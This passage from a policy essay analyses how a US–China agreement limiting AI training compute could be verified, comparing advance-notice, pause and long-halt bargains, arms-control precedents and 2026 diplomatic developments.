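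### Separating the evidence from the secret

The best reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors may not need to see a state's secrets. Re-running work in a sealed room or using zero-knowledge proofs would tell them only whether the check had passed. If these methods worked well enough, a state could make cheating easier to detect without exposing much else.

The verdicts contain too little information for anyone to steal a trillion-parameter model through them. If inspectors check 10,000 pieces of work a year and learn only whether each one passed, they receive at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, a year. The model takes up about a terabyte, which is 800 million times as much.

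The rest of the monitoring system reveals more, because chip counts, power readings and repair requests all describe a country's computing industry. Each failed check may also lead to further disclosures. An inspector who wanted secrets could exploit this by disputing honest results, so the agreement should limit how much an operator must reveal before an independent panel reviews the dispute.

Negotiators need a property that Daley calls filterability, which means that an inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but no one has shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state. Researchers would have to test what leaks when requests are repeated over many years and when the answers are combined with data from outside the agreement. No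 safeguard can restrict what a rival infers from its own satellites and spies.

Daley proposes that governments, companies and independent scientists start joint tests before anyone negotiates a treaty. As a precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the global nuclear test ban. Two decades would be far too slow for AI, but short exercises could begin unofficially. They could measure how often a method misses a training run, how much information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. Sceptics could then argue about measured risks, although both sides would have to trust the people who ran the tests.

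### Three bargains compared

How much access a state must give depends on what it has promised. Daley's reference case requires the least access. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and would forbid such a run only if it was undeclared or inspectors could not monitor it.

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in 2026. As Gan summarizes it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In 2035 they pause frontier development at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, they declare their compute, open their research to each other and train models only in audited clusters.

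The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the three.

| | Advance notice | Cap with monitored exceptions | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Daley's reference case | Plan A | The draft by Scher and colleagues |
| What inspectors must establish | No large run went undeclared | No frontier training took place outside the rules | No run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, even on small hidden clusters |
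| Duration | Not specified | 11 years, including a five-year pause | Indefinite |
| If inspectors miss one run | The rival loses its warning | The cheat may overtake a paused rival | The cheat may build what the treaty exists to prevent |

#### Advance notice

Under an advance-notice arrangement, both sides keep developing AI, so a state that cheats gains less over its rival than it would during a pause. If the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could also tolerate much larger gaps in their records than the draft treaty allows. A reasonable first term would be a few years, after which the parties could renew or replace the arrangement.

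The warning has to come early enough for the rival to act on it. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 117 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the run began when a 30-day notice period ended, the rival would have 147 days' warning before it finished. With a million chips, the run would take 12 days and the rival would have only 42. The notice period therefore has to grow as chip stocks grow.

Governments could probably accept this advance-notice bargain most easily, but it would do the least for safety. A developer could declare a dangerous run, let inspectors monitor it and finish it legally. News of the run might push the rival to start its own sooner. Advance notice is most useful for preventing surprise and preparing the parties for a stricter agreement. By the end of the first term, they would have a chip inventory, a working inspectorate and some experience of resolving false alarms.

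#### A cap with monitored exceptions

Gan uses a simple model to ask how long two governments could keep up a pause like Plan A's. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first it gets 81% of its progress from techniques that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

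In the model, computing capacity doubles every six months even during the pause, which cuts this catch-up time to 5.74 months after two years. To deter a secret restart, the leader needs more monitoring each year, and cooperation lasts only while this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause. On Gan's numbers, the monitoring cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

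Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. If each country instead carries out matching safety research that the other can verify, the limit is 25.5 months. Either change alone leaves the limit well short of Plan A's 60 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

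Gan presents these as illustrations, and they depend on assumed values such as a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The model also omits Coe and Vaynman's problem, since it counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the first day, so governments that disliked the exposure as much as the expense would never start the pause.

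A pause in training should come with a limit on chips. If both countries froze their chip stocks, a secret restart would still be tempting, but it would not become faster every month. Companies would resist this freeze more than a pause in frontier training because they need new chips to serve customers.

#### A long halt

A halt under the draft treaty requires the most intrusive access for the longest time, along with limits on research. A government might accept these terms if it believed that superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens no matter who built it. A government that thought the danger was small or distant would see little benefit in return for the sovereignty and industry it gave up.

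The same belief would also keep states in a halt. If the halt worked and ten years passed without a disaster, the belief could fade and the halt could lose support. Its defenders would then have to persuade a new generation of officials to keep paying for protection against a disaster none of them had seen.

### What past treaties can predict

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Others let states report on themselves or raise concerns with one another, and the strictest included a right of access to verify compliance. States made 17 agreements of the strictest kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

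The figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are preliminary. They do show that signing an agreement is much easier than agreeing to verification. States can still gain something from an unverified treaty. Tefera and colleagues note that 111 states signed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions and that it damaged the reputations of states that used them. But the United States, Russia and China did not join. A compute agreement without the United States and China would leave out most frontier training.

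The counts are much less useful for estimating the odds of a compute agreement. If verified agreements arrived at random and at a steady rate, two in 20 years would imply a 39% chance of at least one in any five-year period, while the rate of the 1990s would imply a chance of over 99.9%. Both figures cover agreements on any weapon among any group of states. The database also leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show how often states that seek verification get it.

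The clustering in the 1990s suggests that politics matters a lot. Tefera and colleagues think verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. That requirement may be too strict, since inspection is most useful when trust is low. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections under the INF Treaty while they still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

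*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scored the verification in 31 agreements from the same database on a scale of 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of verification methods and the depth of access. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the Iran nuclear deal at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, although biological weapons can be extremely dangerous.

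Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but Miars and colleagues think political symmetry better explains the top scores. Two states with similar capabilities can each demand the same concessions they make. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. But the Iran deal ranked fourth despite being very one-sided, so symmetry isn't necessary when one side badly wants something else, in this case sanctions relief.

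For AI, Miars and colleagues expect states to agree more easily on reporting duties and inspections triggered by events than on deep access to systems and training data. Daley's bargain fits that expectation much better than the draft treaty's does.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In September, Chinese and US officials held a first discussion during their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

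At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said future discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be central to governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

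Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

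These steps could create some of the offices that a compute agreement would need, though none of them limits training compute or opens a data center to inspection. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on which incidents to share and employ technical staff to share them. An office that already receives incident reports could later receive notices of large training runs.

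Whether that happens depends on the leaders' government agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more pessimistic, and said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that September's modest results may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

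#### Proposals modelled on nuclear controls

US and Chinese experts have suggested further steps through a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two sets of proposals from September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI systems deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

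They borrow from nuclear diplomacy aimed at preventing accidents, which needs much less access than counting weapons does. A hotline requires no inspectors. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is almost impossible to verify, but each side has its own reasons to keep it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there is more room for agreements where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. Success there would be weak evidence that either government would let the other inspect its data centers.

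#### Competing pressures in Washington

Some people in the AI industry have called for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for pacing frontier development. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a 22 November essay that researchers would have to depart from their "default path" for people to keep control. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

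Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also reportedly said that he and Xi both want regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The statements may be compatible if he means domestic rules or a bilateral deal. An international inspectorate with authority over American companies would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to globalist regulation. The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it gives China no right to check anything.

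American chip policy also makes a shared agreement less likely. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centers abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it also makes it harder to negotiate one of the safer exit arrangements, in which China places its chips in a third country. China would have little reason to do that if Washington could cut off its access to computing there.

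### The case against signing

There is a real danger that China would cheat, which is a reason to demand inspections before agreeing to a limit. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research organization, argues that China benefits when others slow down while it tries to speed up. China could make the same accusation against the United States, which leads in AI and is trying to restrict China's access to chips. In Coe and Vaynman's model, neither side has to trust the other if monitoring catches cheating in time for the other side to respond.

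The strength of the reply depends on how well monitoring can detect cheating. It is fairly strong for an undeclared run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a large site, but much weaker for one of 10²⁴ FLOP on a thousand hidden chips. Someone who expects China to cheat could therefore reasonably accept advance notice of large runs but reject the draft treaty.

Checks on companies do not fully answer the objection either, because a government could enforce the rules strictly on private developers while secretly exempting a military programme. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and they caution that legal and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

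**AI is not a weapon.** NIPP also argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs: "compute, fabs [chip factories], talent, energy". This is a persuasive objection to counting AI capabilities, but a compute agreement would monitor compute and fabs, which are physical and countable. Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that the breadth of AI's uses matters more for how burdensome inspections would be than for whether these inputs can be counted.

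**A leading state may see nothing to gain.** Daley accepts that a state which expects a durable and decisive advantage has no reason to give its rival a warning. But the state may be wrong about how long its lead will last. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and in Gan's model a leader that paused alone would lose a six-month lead within a year. A mutual pause would preserve the lead for as long as both sides complied.

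The calculation depends heavily on how dangerous the leader thinks a race would be. Suppose that, barring catastrophe, it expects to get 80% of the benefits of advanced AI by racing and 60% under an agreement. If the agreement removed all risk of catastrophe, the leader should prefer it when racing carries more than a 25% risk. If the agreement only halved the risk, the threshold would rise to 40%. But if the leader could keep its 80% share under the agreement, even a small reduction in risk might justify accepting inspections.

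An agreement that preserves the American lead would appeal to Washington, but Beijing would be harder to persuade. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead, and Trump does not want to share it. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it may see a freeze as permanent second place. It would probably ask for something in return, such as access to better chips or a larger share of future growth in compute. This disagreement over shares looks at least as hard to resolve as the fear of cheating.

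### Whether the next government would stay

The AI talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Trump has two years left in office. The talks also grew out of trade negotiations, and the current trade truce has a deadline in January 2027. A quarrel over minerals or export controls could interrupt AI inspections, just as the war in Ukraine helped to end New START inspections. The parties should give a compute agreement its own staff, budget and meeting schedule, so that suspending trade talks does not automatically suspend inspections.

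The legal form of an agreement also affects whether states sign and stay in. A US president can make a political agreement quickly, but the next president can drop it just as quickly, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so opponents can demand stricter verification, and the Chinese government may then reject the extra access. If the Senate approves, though, leaving is more conspicuous, and a law that makes companies keep records can remain in force under a president who dislikes the agreement.

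A first agreement on advance notice could start as a political commitment, because little would be lost if it failed. Decommissioning chips or accepting a long pause on a political commitment alone would be reckless. Before taking those steps, each government would need evidence that inspections could continue through a trade dispute, a military crisis and at least one change of leadership on the other side.
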